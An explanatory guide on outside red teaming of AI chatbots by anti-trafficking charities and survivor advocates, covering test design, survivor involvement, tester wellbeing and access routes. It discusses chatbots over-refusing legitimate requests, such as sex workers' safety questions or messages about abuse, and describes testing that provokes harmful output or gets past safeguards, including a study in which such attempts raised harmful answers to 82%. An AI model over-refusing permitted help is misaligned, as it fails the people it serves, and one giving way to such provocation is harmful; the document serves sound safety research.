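# Independent red teaming of AI systems by civil society and survivor advocates

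## What outside red teaming is and why advocates ask for it

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a vulnerable user would, to find harmful behaviour before or after release. With generative AI, testers mostly type requests into a chatbot or an image generator and record the output. Developers, the companies that build AI models or offer them to the public, run such tests themselves or pay others to run them. Outside red teaming is red teaming by people the developer has neither hired nor selected. Anti-trafficking organisations, child-protection charities and survivor advocates ask for it. Survivor advocates are people who have lived through trafficking or sexual exploitation and who work, paid or unpaid, to prevent it or to support others. These groups want to test for the harms they know and to publish what they find without the developer's permission.

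Suppose a small anti-trafficking charity wants to know whether a popular chatbot would help someone write a deceptive job advert. Its caseworkers know what these adverts look like because their clients answered them. The adverts offered hotel work abroad with flights paid and no experience needed, and the clients' passports were confiscated on arrival. The charity could ask the chatbot to write one, but to the developer that request would look exactly like a trafficker's. The terms of use probably forbid it, and the charity may lose its account for trying. It could ask the company for permission, but it might never hear back. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that several companies did not answer the research team's requests to test their closed models. No company refused, but the team left those models untested. This is a mild case of gatekeeping, meaning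 control by a company, state or established institution over who may test, what they may test and what they may publish.

The worry about adverts has some basis. The Exodus Road, an anti-trafficking charity, warns that easily accessible AI tools are increasing the threat from false job offers. Freedom Collaborative's *A new campaign highlights the hidden trafficking risks of overseas job offers* announces a campaign, informed by survivors' experience, that warns jobseekers about offers leading to cyber-scam centres, where captives are forced to defraud strangers online. The fullest treatment is *New Frontiers* (2024), a policy brief by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Bali Process, a forum of mostly Asia-Pacific members that works against people smuggling and trafficking. The OSCE expected deceptive and coercive online recruitment to be traffickers'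 most common use of generative AI, partly because a chatbot can supply the language and cultural detail of communities that recruiters could not reach before. It also explained that ordinary safeguards might miss this use. Commercial chatbots tend to catch an outright threat, but a recruiting message reads like millions of harmless ones because the text does not reveal the crime behind the offer.

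The OSCE acknowledged that hardly anyone had researched what traffickers do with these tools, so much of its brief is prediction. A red team could establish whether a given chatbot would help a trafficker, but not how many traffickers ask for such help.

### The harms in question

The Palermo Protocol, the United Nations treaty on human trafficking, defines the crime, and the OSCE breaks the definition into three elements: an act (recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person), a means (such as force, coercion, fraud, deception or the abuse of someone's vulnerability) and a purpose, which is exploitation. If the victim is under eighteen, the act and the purpose are enough. Victims don't have to cross a border or even travel, because harbouring someone counts as an act. In labour trafficking, the exploitation is forced work or servitude, and in the scam centres it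 also includes forced crime. In sex trafficking, it is prostitution or another form of sexual exploitation. The charity's advert would be recruitment by deception and could be used for either kind of trafficking.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, including AI-generated images where the law treats them as such. It sets a hard limit on testing, because a tester who gets a model to produce it may have committed a crime. Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) are nude or sexual pictures of a person, photographed or AI-generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Traffickers can also threaten to release sexual images, and the OSCE lists such images of potential victims, including minors, among the likely uses of deepfakes, which are synthetic images or video of real people.

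Some testers play a person in danger rather than a criminal. For example, a tester might pose as someone whose former partner has put spyware on their phone and ask a chatbot what to do. NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* reports that chatbots often answer such questions poorly.

### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red team" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions a much older counterpart, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. Computer security specialists later adopted red teaming, breaking into an organisation's systems to show how a real intruder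 would do it.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, also traces red teaming to computer hacking, a history more useful to advocates. In the 1980s governments and the press treated hackers as criminals. By the late 1990s some hackers were publishing the flaws they found on open mailing lists to push companies to fix them, and in 1998 the US Senate invited members of one group, L0pht, to testify on computer security. By the early 2010s firms such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. Advocates who want to test chatbots without permission are asking for roughly the same change in how outside testers of AI are treated.

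Generative AI made red teaming a matter of public policy within a year of ChatGPT's release. In August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to provoke large language models into harmful output. That October an executive order by President Biden defined AI red teaming as structured testing, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers". The US government has since rescinded the order, but the assumption that red teamers work with developers is still common. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that policy discussion often focuses on pre-release tests by developers or their contractors and overlooks independent tests.

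Red teaming's military origin has influenced what testers look for. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red teaming datasets. They argue that the field inherited a view of danger as a hostile person attacking the system. Harm to ordinary users during ordinary use doesn't fit that view well. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

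People use the term "red teaming" to mean different things. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by developers on their own models, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what should follow from it. Some testers were crowdworkers or conference visitors with 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, and in others language models did the testing. When time was short, some testers repeatedly returned to whatever was easiest to provoke. All six exercises turned up harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and none led the developer to hold a model back. Although the models are now old, readers still learn almost nothing from a company's bare statement that it has red teamed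 its product. Feffer and colleagues thought that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

Singh and colleagues are more hopeful about the practice but also more worried about whom it serves. From 26 interviews and observation at three public events, they identified four usual steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, then analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. They see value in all four steps but object that the public is involved only after the system exists, and may then serve as a resource for the developer rather than as the party whose interests need protection. Red teaming in the public interest, as they use the phrase, would also examine the organisation that built the model and the society it affects, and would require an accountable response to the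 findings.

### Who tests, and what else goes by a similar name

Longpre and colleagues place evaluations along a scale of independence. In first-party testing, the developer's own staff do the work. In second-party testing, the developer hires someone else. Third-party testers, such as the charity with the job advert, are independent of the developer and, strictly, are not selected by it either. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts for help. Gillespie and colleagues note that such partners often receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of wages. Because the company chose these outsiders, their work is closer to second-party testing.

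People also confuse red teaming with three other ways of exposing dangers. An audit assesses a system or company against stated criteria, usually with access to non-public information. Incident reporting records harm that has already happened. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, usually from inside the organisation.

| | Who acts | What they can see | Who chose them | Who may publish |
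|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Testers playing an adversary or a vulnerable user | Often only inputs and outputs, as any user does; staff and contractors may see more | The developer, or for third-party testers nobody but themselves | The developer decides for staff and contractors; third parties decide for themselves, at some legal risk |
| Audit | An assessor with set criteria | Internal records and systems, as far as contract or law allows | The company or a regulator | Whoever the contract or law names |
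| Incident reporting | Anyone who suffered or noticed the harm | What happened in real use | Nobody | The person reporting, and any public register that accepts the report |
| Whistleblowing | Usually an employee or contractor | Internal documents and conduct | The employer, for a different job | The insider, with legal protection that varies by country and by recipient |

Red teaming overlaps a little with whistleblowing. A staff red teamer whose employer ignores a finding may have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and then has to choose between silence and whistleblowing. Red teaming is easier to distinguish from incident reporting. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, stated or implied, and an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The charity has found a flaw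 if the chatbot writes the advert it asks for, whereas an incident has occurred if a woman answers an advert that a trafficker obtained the same way. Feffer and colleagues repeat a caution from earlier security writers that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about their weaknesses.

### The case for an outside check

Developers decide what to test for, and their own interests influence the choice. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. The comparison covered seven subjects, including bias, harmful content and privacy. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content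 and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. The researchers also found through interviews that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. Trafficking was not among the seven subjects, so the comparison supports the advocates' case only by analogy. Outside evaluation also has a limit, because only developers can say with authority where their training data came from or what their content moderators endure.

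According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), most people able to red team at scale work for the AI labs. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to block the release.

Another issue is who defines the harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe the views of affected communities as "often absent or tokenized" in safety evaluation. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that a homogeneous team risks missing subtler forms of stereotyping that the people stereotyped would notice, though the work can be taxing for those who take part.

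Some outside tests suggest that safeguards are strongest on topics that have received public attention. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit, worked with a Stanford Medicine laboratory to test four leading chatbots. They handled explicit talk of suicide better than before, but were consistently poor at recognising other mental health conditions in teenagers. *AI platforms offer promise in limiting the illegal wildlife trade* (Miller, 2026) describes tests by two University of Kent academics, in which chatbots did better overall than a Google search at preventing potentially illegal purchases. But the safeguards were strongest for tigers and chimpanzees and weakest for corals, tarantulas and orchids, which are of equal concern to conservationists.

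Trafficking may be one of the risks that AI safety work has overlooked. The OSCE judged in 2024 that debate on AI safety had not sufficiently considered it. Attention has grown since, and newer policy work includes the Council of Europe's *AI and human trafficking* (2026). In *Synthetic Proximity*, Levesque calls for anti-trafficking organisations and AI safety researchers to coordinate. Specialists have already tested chatbots for a related risk. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the Christchurch Call Foundation, founded after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising their users.

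### The case for caution

A trafficker could pose as a charity to become a tester. The history of hacking gives some ground for this fear, since Singh and colleagues record that some hackers led a "double life", combining legitimate security work with often illegal activity. The risk depends on what testers receive. Black-box access, which shows only inputs and outputs, gives a trafficker nothing beyond what an ordinary account provides. The danger grows when testers get a model without its safeguards, as experts sometimes do, or a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that shields good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or account suspension.

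Publishing a report on how a safeguard failed can teach others to defeat it. Feffer and colleagues found developers reluctant to release full results and suggest this fear as one reason, although in one of their six cases the developer published 38,961 attacks for others to use in testing. A charity can reduce the risk by publishing that a chatbot wrote the adverts, how often and in which languages, while withholding the wording of its prompts, but sceptical readers then cannot repeat the test.

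The objection outside groups should take most seriously is that many tests are weak. In late 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of ChatGPT that used four accounts with the birth dates of 13-year-olds, one each in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), 41% of 120 opening prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs drew harmful answers. The share rose to 82% after the researchers tried to get round the safeguards on the rest. A child who simply asked might see a rate closer to 41%, and a persistent one a rate closer to 82%. The study counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even if it also carried a warning. That rule is defensible but raises the total. The linked parent accounts received two alerts in Ireland, one in Britain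 and none in North America, but one account per country is too few to tell a national difference from chance.

The study shows that these failures happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often real teenagers encounter them. In an earlier, larger study, the same group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. The Associated Press also reviewed more than three hours of those exchanges, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Developers' own tests are not always easier to check. The public could see specific examples of failures in only half of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

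## Forming a team with survivors and choosing what to test

The charity in the earlier example already has one good test, because its clients told its caseworkers what the job adverts looked like. But the advert is only the start of a trafficking case. To test for the later stages, a team has to know how traffickers keep control of people, what victims ask for and how they word it, and what still troubles them years later. Developers' testers rarely know this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites earlier research that most employee red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

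A small team could consist of two or three survivors with different experiences, a caseworker, someone to run the tests and keep records, and a lawyer to consult. Survivors can do much of their most useful work before testing begins, by identifying which harms matter, describing how a real request would sound, and deciding what a safe answer would contain.

### How survivors have changed the questions

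The richest source for a test plan is an interview study that has little to do with AI, *Digital Technologies and Human Trafficking* (Stephenson, Ramjit and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 21 people over Zoom between July and September 2024: 16 professional advocates, three advocates who had survived trafficking, and two other survivors. The advocates worked for 14 organisations, mostly in New York and Wisconsin. The researchers asked how traffickers had used technology, how survivors had coped and what might have helped, then sorted the answers into themes.

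Surveillance came up most, especially location tracking. Traffickers often tell victims they are being tracked, whereas abusive partners often hide it, because traffickers want victims to move around and work but be too afraid to leave. Blackmail was the next most common topic, and it frequently involved sexual images. Traffickers also impersonated their victims, opening phone lines and posting adverts in the victims' names so that the evidence pointed away from themselves. Some rang so often that the victim's phone became unusable. Old images and accounts continued to affect survivors after they escaped, and fear of being found kept some of them off social media and job sites.

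Advocates who suspected that a trafficker was tracking someone sometimes left the tracker in place and were careful about where they went, because removing it would raise suspicion. A tester who didn't know this would probably mark a chatbot's answer as correct if it told the user to delete the tracking app immediately, since most technically minded people would give the same advice.

Only five of the 21 participants had lived through trafficking, so much of what Stephenson and colleagues learned came from caseworkers. Tom Sharkey, an industrial engineer at Clemson University, began assembling a team of engineers, social scientists and survivors in 2018 to build computational models of trafficking networks. In that project, survivors themselves corrected the research. According to Clemson University's *How human-trafficking survivors made research more realistic*, the early models covered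 only commercial sex. The survivors explained that traffickers also make people sell drugs, steal and commit fraud, and the team added forced crime to the models. The survivors also had the team drop labels that didn't match real life. When the researchers framed a question about daily earnings, the survivors pointed out that trafficking doesn't run in eight-hour shifts.

Sharkey, Martin and colleagues argue in *Realistic Computational Modeling of Human Trafficking Requires Lived Experience Experts* that computational methods are only as good as the assumptions and data behind them. The same is true of a test plan. A team that thinks of trafficking only as the sale of sex probably won't check what a chatbot tells someone charged with a theft that a trafficker forced them to commit.

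Survivors can also affect whether a project goes ahead. In *Reframing AI-for-Good*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues describe setting out to detect trafficking by analysing online escort adverts. They developed a procedure called Radical Questioning, which a team works through before designing anything, and which may lead it to conclude that it should build nothing. The team defines the problem and asks who benefits from that definition, identifies everyone affected, looks for complications, maps the ethical concerns, and keeps returning to the affected people for comment.

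Survivor-led organisations told the researchers that many survivors do not want the police to rescue them, and that some care more about education or residency than about prosecuting anyone. The researchers also learned that courts depend heavily on victims' testimony, which judges and lawyers may discount because of stigma or because trauma has made it inconsistent. Because the researchers asked people early, they were able to give up detection and begin designing a tool that survivors could use to record and control their own evidence. They have not yet shown that the tool works.

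None of these researchers tested a chatbot, and none compared a team that included survivors with one that did not. Clemson's account comes from its own news office, and Nair and colleagues describe their own project. The closest work on AI is *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, which concerns a different harm. There is decent evidence that survivors notice wrong assumptions that specialists miss, but the claim that they would find more failures in an AI system is still an inference. The first teams could check this by recording who proposed each test and which tests found failures.

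### A test plan by stage

Advocates can sort their ideas by the stages of a trafficking case. At each stage, an AI system could do harm by helping the exploiter or by failing the victim. The table gives one example of each.

| Stage | Helping an exploiter | Failing a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Writing a false job offer suited to a particular community | Reassuring someone that a suspicious offer is genuine |
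| Transport | Preparing a false account of the journey for a recruit to give officials | Giving a wrong answer about immigration status |
| Control | Drafting threats or helping to monitor someone | Refusing to discuss abuse because the message mentions sex or violence |
| Exploitation | Writing adverts or messages in the victim's name | Treating a person whom a trafficker forced into crime as an ordinary offender |
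| Exit | Helping to find someone who has left | Recommending a service that cannot help, such as one that removes images only of children |

These are things to test for, not known failures. The stages help organise the tests but don't describe every case. Some victims never travel, and Stephenson and colleagues note that survivors may leave and return several times, sometimes to a different trafficker.

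The failures in the right-hand column are hard to test because the team must know the correct answer. Immigration law differs between countries and changes often, so a lawyer should write the reference answer and date it. The team must also consider whether a victim could act on the advice. Traffickers often hold the identity documents of people from abroad, and one advocate told Stephenson and colleagues that a person without an ID or passport can't get a phone line. Such a person might be unable to follow a chatbot's correct advice to ring a hotline.

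Questions about forced crime need local knowledge too. New York has a law that vacates survivors' criminal convictions, and a New Yorker could lose a job or a home if a chatbot's answer left it out. On image removal, Stephenson and colleagues reported that the service people mentioned most, Take It Down, accepted only requests about people under 18. StopNCII, the equivalent for adults, required the person to have a copy of the image, and trafficking survivors often don't. One survivor asked a pornography site to remove videos of her abuse, and the site refused because she was not the person who had posted them. A chatbot that only told her to contact the site would be suggesting something she had already tried without success.

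Some requests look the same whether a victim or an exploiter sends them. One survivor in the study remembered another survivor who wanted to find their own child through social media, and a trafficker looking for someone who had escaped might ask for much the same help. A team should therefore test the exploiter's request and the victim's request as a pair and publish both results. If it published only the result for the exploiter's request, a developer could improve its score by making the chatbot refuse everyone.

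#### From an experience to a test

A team may want to test whether a chatbot recognises trafficking when the user doesn't. One advocate told Stephenson and colleagues that people search online for what will happen if their boyfriend takes their phone. Someone who searches for that may never have thought of the word "trafficking", so a test that contains the word would not cover their case.

The survivors on the team could turn this into a short scenario, with variations in which the person in control is an employer or a parent. Before running it, they would agree with the caseworker on what a safe answer includes. They might want the chatbot to recognise the pattern of control, ask whether anyone else reads the user's messages, and suggest a way of getting help that doesn't require a phone call. They might also agree that advice to confront the boyfriend counts as a failure, however sympathetic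 the rest of the answer is. Writing these criteria down first matters because people who have seen a fluent answer tend to find reasons to accept it.

A small charity will have more scenarios than it has time to test. It could rank them by how serious the harm would be, how likely an ordinary user is to meet it, and whether anybody could fix it. For legal reasons, it should exclude anything that might produce CSAM. Survivors should have a large say in the ranking. *The Modern Slavery Core Outcome Set* (Jannesari, Damara and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent from research on recovery. It produced a survivor-driven consensus on which outcomes matter most, after finding that the field had none. A charity can do something much simpler by asking each survivor to rank the scenarios alone and then discussing where the lists differ.

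### Whose experience the plan reflects

Two or three survivors cannot represent everyone who has been through trafficking, and people in the field disagree about who gets to speak. *We Name It So We Can Repair It* (Ash, Taylorcox and colleagues, 2023), written by a group of survivor leaders in the United States, lists being a survivor of sex trafficking as a form of privilege within the anti-trafficking sector, alongside being white or born in the US. Sex trafficking attracts more media coverage and money than labour trafficking, so its survivors have more influence. Some of them have harassed survivors of labour trafficking or dismissed their experience.

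A test plan can easily repeat this imbalance. All 19 advocates in the study by Stephenson and colleagues had worked with survivors of sex trafficking, but only 12 had also worked with survivors of other forced labour, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of their sample was thin. A team that relied on the study alone would write many scenarios about sexual blackmail and few about withheld wages or a camera in the kitchen where a domestic worker sleeps. It could correct this by recruiting survivors of labour trafficking from the start and reserving part of the plan for them. Ash and colleagues also warn partners abroad against copying their recommendations, because everyone in their group works in the US and American models of survivor leadership have done harm elsewhere. A charity outside the US would need to recruit survivors locally and draw up its own list of what to test.

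Some people whose experience fits the legal definition of trafficking don't use the word about themselves. According to Ash and colleagues, organisations often leave them out for that reason. But they would be useful testers, because they know how someone describes the situation without the sector's vocabulary, as most victims would when talking to a chatbot.

Survivors will also disagree about what a good answer is. Some would want a chatbot to urge the user to call the police. Others would consider that dangerous, particularly for someone without legal residency or with a record of crimes they were forced to commit. Ash and colleagues observe that funders and executives often feel they must decide which survivor is right. A red team doesn't have to decide, because it can mark the scenario as contested, record how the chatbot answered and publish both opinions.

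#### Objections from sex workers

Sex workers' organisations have a longer-standing complaint that technology meant to stop trafficking often harms sex workers. Nair and colleagues explain that detection tools search escort adverts for supposed warning signs, but the people who label the training examples disagree about what exploitation is, and many adverts come from people who work by choice. A false alarm can bring the police to their door. Some of the signs are crude. Treating "petite" as a hint that the person is a child, for example, directs suspicion at Asian women. Sex workers then avoid certain words or stop advertising, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

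Legislation has had similar results. FOSTA/SESTA, a US law, made online platforms liable for content that aids trafficking. Stephenson and colleagues describe how this led platforms to remove sex workers, who lost access to resources they used to find work and stay safe.

Red teaming could repeat this mistake. Suppose the charity reports that a chatbot helped to write an escort advert. The developer's easiest response is to make the chatbot refuse anything that mentions sex work, including questions about how to screen out violent clients. The charity's report would then have made the chatbot worse for sex workers and for trafficking victims who describe themselves as sex workers. A plan should therefore include scenarios, ideally written by sex workers, in which an adult who sells sex by choice asks for legal or safety information, and should count a refusal as a failure.

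A red team may be unable to bring everyone together. Some anti-trafficking organisations regard all sex work as exploitation, and many sex workers do not want to work with them. Two of the 14 organisations in the study by Stephenson and colleagues followed practices that the researchers considered harmful to sex workers. The researchers still interviewed their staff, because these organisations serve survivors, but treated their accounts critically. Ash and colleagues suggest letting survivors who are in conflict contribute without sharing a space. A red team could likewise consult sex workers' groups separately from anti-trafficking organisations.

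Nair and colleagues mention that access to survivors can depend on "complex gatekeeping structures". A charity that invites only survivors who agree with its policies acts like a developer that picks friendly testers.

### Tokenism, pay and consent

Ash and colleagues write that tokenism results when organisations call on survivors to lead without giving them enough support or training. Some organisations hire survivors only for their trauma and their willingness to talk about it, in roles with no decision-making power. Others put survivors in professional jobs without teaching them the skills they need. Ash and colleagues also describe organisations that regularly ask survivors for feedback and don't act on it, treat one person as the voice of a whole group, or attribute a survivor's criticism to trauma. When a survivor refuses a task, some organisations find a newer or poorer survivor who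 will agree. Ash and colleagues recommend pausing to consider why the first person refused.

A red team can guard against some of this with ordinary procedures. It can record what survivors proposed, what became of each proposal, and why any were dropped. It can also give survivors a vote on which tests to run and what to publish. If nothing survivors say could change the plan, the charity is only asking them to endorse it. Nair and colleagues set up an advisory board that includes survivors to oversee their tool. When they first approached survivor-led groups, they asked how the groups wanted to be involved before asking for any input, and they accepted that the answers might end the project.

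Well-meaning organisations most often fail survivors on pay. Ash and colleagues report that survivors have borrowed fuel money from one another after speaking at federal policy events, and have turned to crowdfunding while working on behalf of well-funded organisations. Fees seldom covered travel, childcare or the hours people needed to recover. Some survivors who were due to be paid on completion redid the work several times after the funder's comments, and occasionally were never paid. Ash and colleagues recommend paying expenses in advance and counting debriefing as working time.

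A charity should therefore pay red teamers by the hour. A bounty for each flaw, like those hackers receive, would reward people for continuing when they ought to stop. Stephenson and colleagues offered every participant a $25 gift card and told them they could pause or end the interview at any time without losing it. That sum might be enough for a single interview, but not for weeks of skilled work. The rule about stopping is worth copying exactly, because a right to stop is of little use to someone who needs the money and would lose it by stopping.

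Consent is harder to obtain properly when the charity also provides the survivor's housing or legal help. She may feel that she owes it a favour, or fear losing its support, even if nobody has suggested either. Ash and colleagues advise against asking current clients for their stories because of this sort of pressure. It is safest to recruit through another organisation and look for people who are no longer in danger. Stephenson and colleagues invited only survivors who were in a safe situation.

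The consent form should explain what the person might read or see, who will own the results, and that the developer may object publicly. It should also explain that a survivor can withdraw a scenario before publication, but that afterwards other people will have copied and quoted it. Ash and colleagues want survivors to approve every excerpt before it appears and to have an easy way to revoke consent for further use. *How we value lived experience*, a statement of principles from a trafficking research project, adds the good rule that people in meetings share only what they choose to and nobody tells them how to describe it.

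Some survivors will want a pseudonym and others will want credit. One told Stephenson and colleagues that she now used her real name because hiding still gave her traffickers power over her. The charity should offer the choice and protect those who choose anonymity. The researchers' routine is a useful model. They kept no identifying details except an email address, stored it apart from the interviews, removed names and places from the transcripts and destroyed the recordings. Testing a chatbot adds a risk, because whatever a tester types goes to the developer. Survivors should not use their personal accounts or put real names, dates or places into a prompt.

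### What testing does to testers

Red teaming can distress even people with no history of abuse. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that it differs from content moderation, the job of reviewing harmful posts, because red teamers help create the material. The tester plays a malicious person, imagines what harm could follow, documents what the model produced and starts again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor".

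They base their argument on earlier studies and on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and gathered no new data from testers. In one study they cite, red teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. When researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in virtual reality, participants who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text.

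Pendse and colleagues acknowledge, however, that red teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positively about their tasks. The evidence shows that some testers suffer, but not how many or how survivors of trafficking would fare. Someone who has to imitate the man who trafficked her would probably run a greater risk than the average tester.

Pendse and colleagues propose several protections, most of them untested on red teamers. They borrow de-roling from the theatre, meaning small routines that separate the performer from the part. A tester might use a separate computer profile and username for the malicious role and log out at the end. They also borrow war photographers' idea of treating distressing material like radiation, by tracking and limiting the dose. Each person notes in advance how they usually show stress, such as drinking, tearfulness or missed deadlines, and cuts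 back when those signs appear. Moderators have found small images and silent videos easier to bear. Managers can also vary the work so that nobody spends weeks on one kind of abuse.

A charity could also ask testers to rate how upset they feel before and after each session, so that the team would notice a rise in distress that nobody had mentioned. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* cites one such scale, the Subjective Units of Distress Scale.

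In research on content moderators that Pendse and colleagues review, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This may only mean that people seek professional help when they already feel bad. Still, it suggests that giving testers a counsellor's number is not enough aftercare. Some moderators avoided the counsellors their employers provided because they feared the company would learn what they said, and others worried about traumatising the counsellor. Regular conversations among testers cost little, and any professional help should be confidential and independent of the charity. At Clemson, one of the survivors leads a meditation after each team meeting.

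The rest of the team needs looking after too. Stephenson and colleagues had long experience of listening to accounts of abuse, but found the descriptions in this study more graphic than any they had encountered before. They removed the worst passages from transcripts, took breaks and relied on each other for support. Anyone thinking of joining a red team could ask a question from *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teamers in companies and universities: how does the organisation protect people's mental health when they encounter harmful content? A charity should be able to answer this before it recruits.

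### Whether to ask survivors at all

Given these risks, some people think survivors should not be asked to do this work. Researchers have acted on that view. *Recommendations from Multi-Disciplinary Professionals for Survivor-Informed and Comprehensive Care* explains why a team studying mental health treatment interviewed professionals but no survivors. One reason was that research can hardly avoid re-traumatising survivors. The other was that professionals can recognise patterns across the many cases they see, while each survivor knows one history very well.

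The second reason is partly convincing. Most of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed were professionals, and their answers would be enough for a good test plan. A charity short of time could start with its caseworkers. But the engineers and social scientists at Clemson had left forced crime out of their models until survivors told them about it, and other specialists might make the same kind of mistake. Professionals also tend to meet people who sought help, and may know less about those who never did.

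Survivors can do most of their work without seeing any harmful output, which limits the risk of re-traumatisation. They can choose and rank harms, write scenarios, set out what a safe answer contains and decide what to publish. Somebody else can run the tests and pass on a summary. A survivor who wants to read the answers, perhaps because she would recognise a recruiter's phrase that others would miss, can ask for selected passages.

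This arrangement lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since writing a scenario can bring back memories of the events behind it. Ash and colleagues recommend composite stories for training materials so that nobody has to share their own history, and a red team could likewise combine several cases into each scenario. Nobody knows how much protection this gives. *Ethically Collaborating With Human Trafficking Survivor Leaders* (2026), an interview study of nine survivors, notes that anti-trafficking organisations increasingly call on people with lived experience but that little research has examined how the work affects them.

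Excluding survivors for their own good also has a drawback, because it leaves other people to decide what they can bear, and many survivors have had enough of that. Ash and colleagues sensibly argue that an organisation can't tell a survivor whether she is ready, but it can refuse to offer work it can't make safe. If no survivor wants to take part on the terms the charity can afford, it can still test what its caseworkers know, and it should state in its published results that no survivor helped design the tests.

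## Choosing a route of access

Once the charity has a test plan, it needs access to a system to test. It could open an ordinary account, apply to a developer for research credits, work for a developer as a paid expert, enter a public event or bounty, download a model, or try to place someone inside the company. It should first decide which question it wants to answer, because otherwise it could spend months applying for access it doesn't need.

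### What each depth of access can show

Most outside testers have black-box access. If the charity asks a chatbot for the deceptive hotel advert and gets one, it has shown that the product gives harmful help, but not whether the developer knew. The company may never have thought about trafficking, or it may have found the problem and released the product anyway. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked the request.

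Some testers get a version with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes lending outside experts "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. Organisations testing for cybersecurity and biological risks tried models with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what a model could do for someone who got past them, which matters for biological weapons because so few people could make one unaided. The charity can do without this kind of access in the case of the job advert, because any chatbot that can write an honest advert can write a false one.

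Deeper access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A tester who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, inspect its internal calculations and retrain it to find out how easily someone could train the safeguards away. Another team can also repeat the test a year later on the same model, whereas a company can change its chatbot at any time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls full access to a model's internals white-box and partial access grey-box.

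An outsider needs access to the developer's documents and staff to learn what the developer knew. They could use incident logs and interviews to find out whether anyone had tested for false job offers, whether users had complained, and who decided how to respond.

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model. A tester with a few days and no documentation may miss a fault that someone with the same model and a month would find. They note that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A charity that tests a product already on sale has no such deadline, although limits on requests per account can slow it down.

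### The routes compared

| Route | Who selects the testers | What they can see | Before or after release | Who controls publication | Cost to a small charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product, as an ordinary user | Nobody | Inputs and outputs | After | The charity | Staff time, perhaps a subscription, and the risk of losing the account |
| Researcher-access programme | The developer | Inputs and outputs | After | The charity, within the developer's publication policy | An application and a wait of weeks or months, in return for about $1,000 of free use |
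| Paid expert work | The developer | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Either | Usually the developer, through a confidentiality agreement | The developer pays, but the charity gives up some freedom to publish |
| Public event or bounty | The organiser or developer | Usually inputs and outputs | Usually after | Depends on the rules of the event or bounty | Travel or staff time, with no certainty of a reward |
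| Open-weight model | Nobody | The weights, but no internal records | After | The charity | Technical help and computing power |
| Embedded assessment | The developer | Internal systems, staff and documents, within an agreed scope | Both | The assessor, after the developer has removed sensitive material | Specialists for weeks or months, which few charities could afford |

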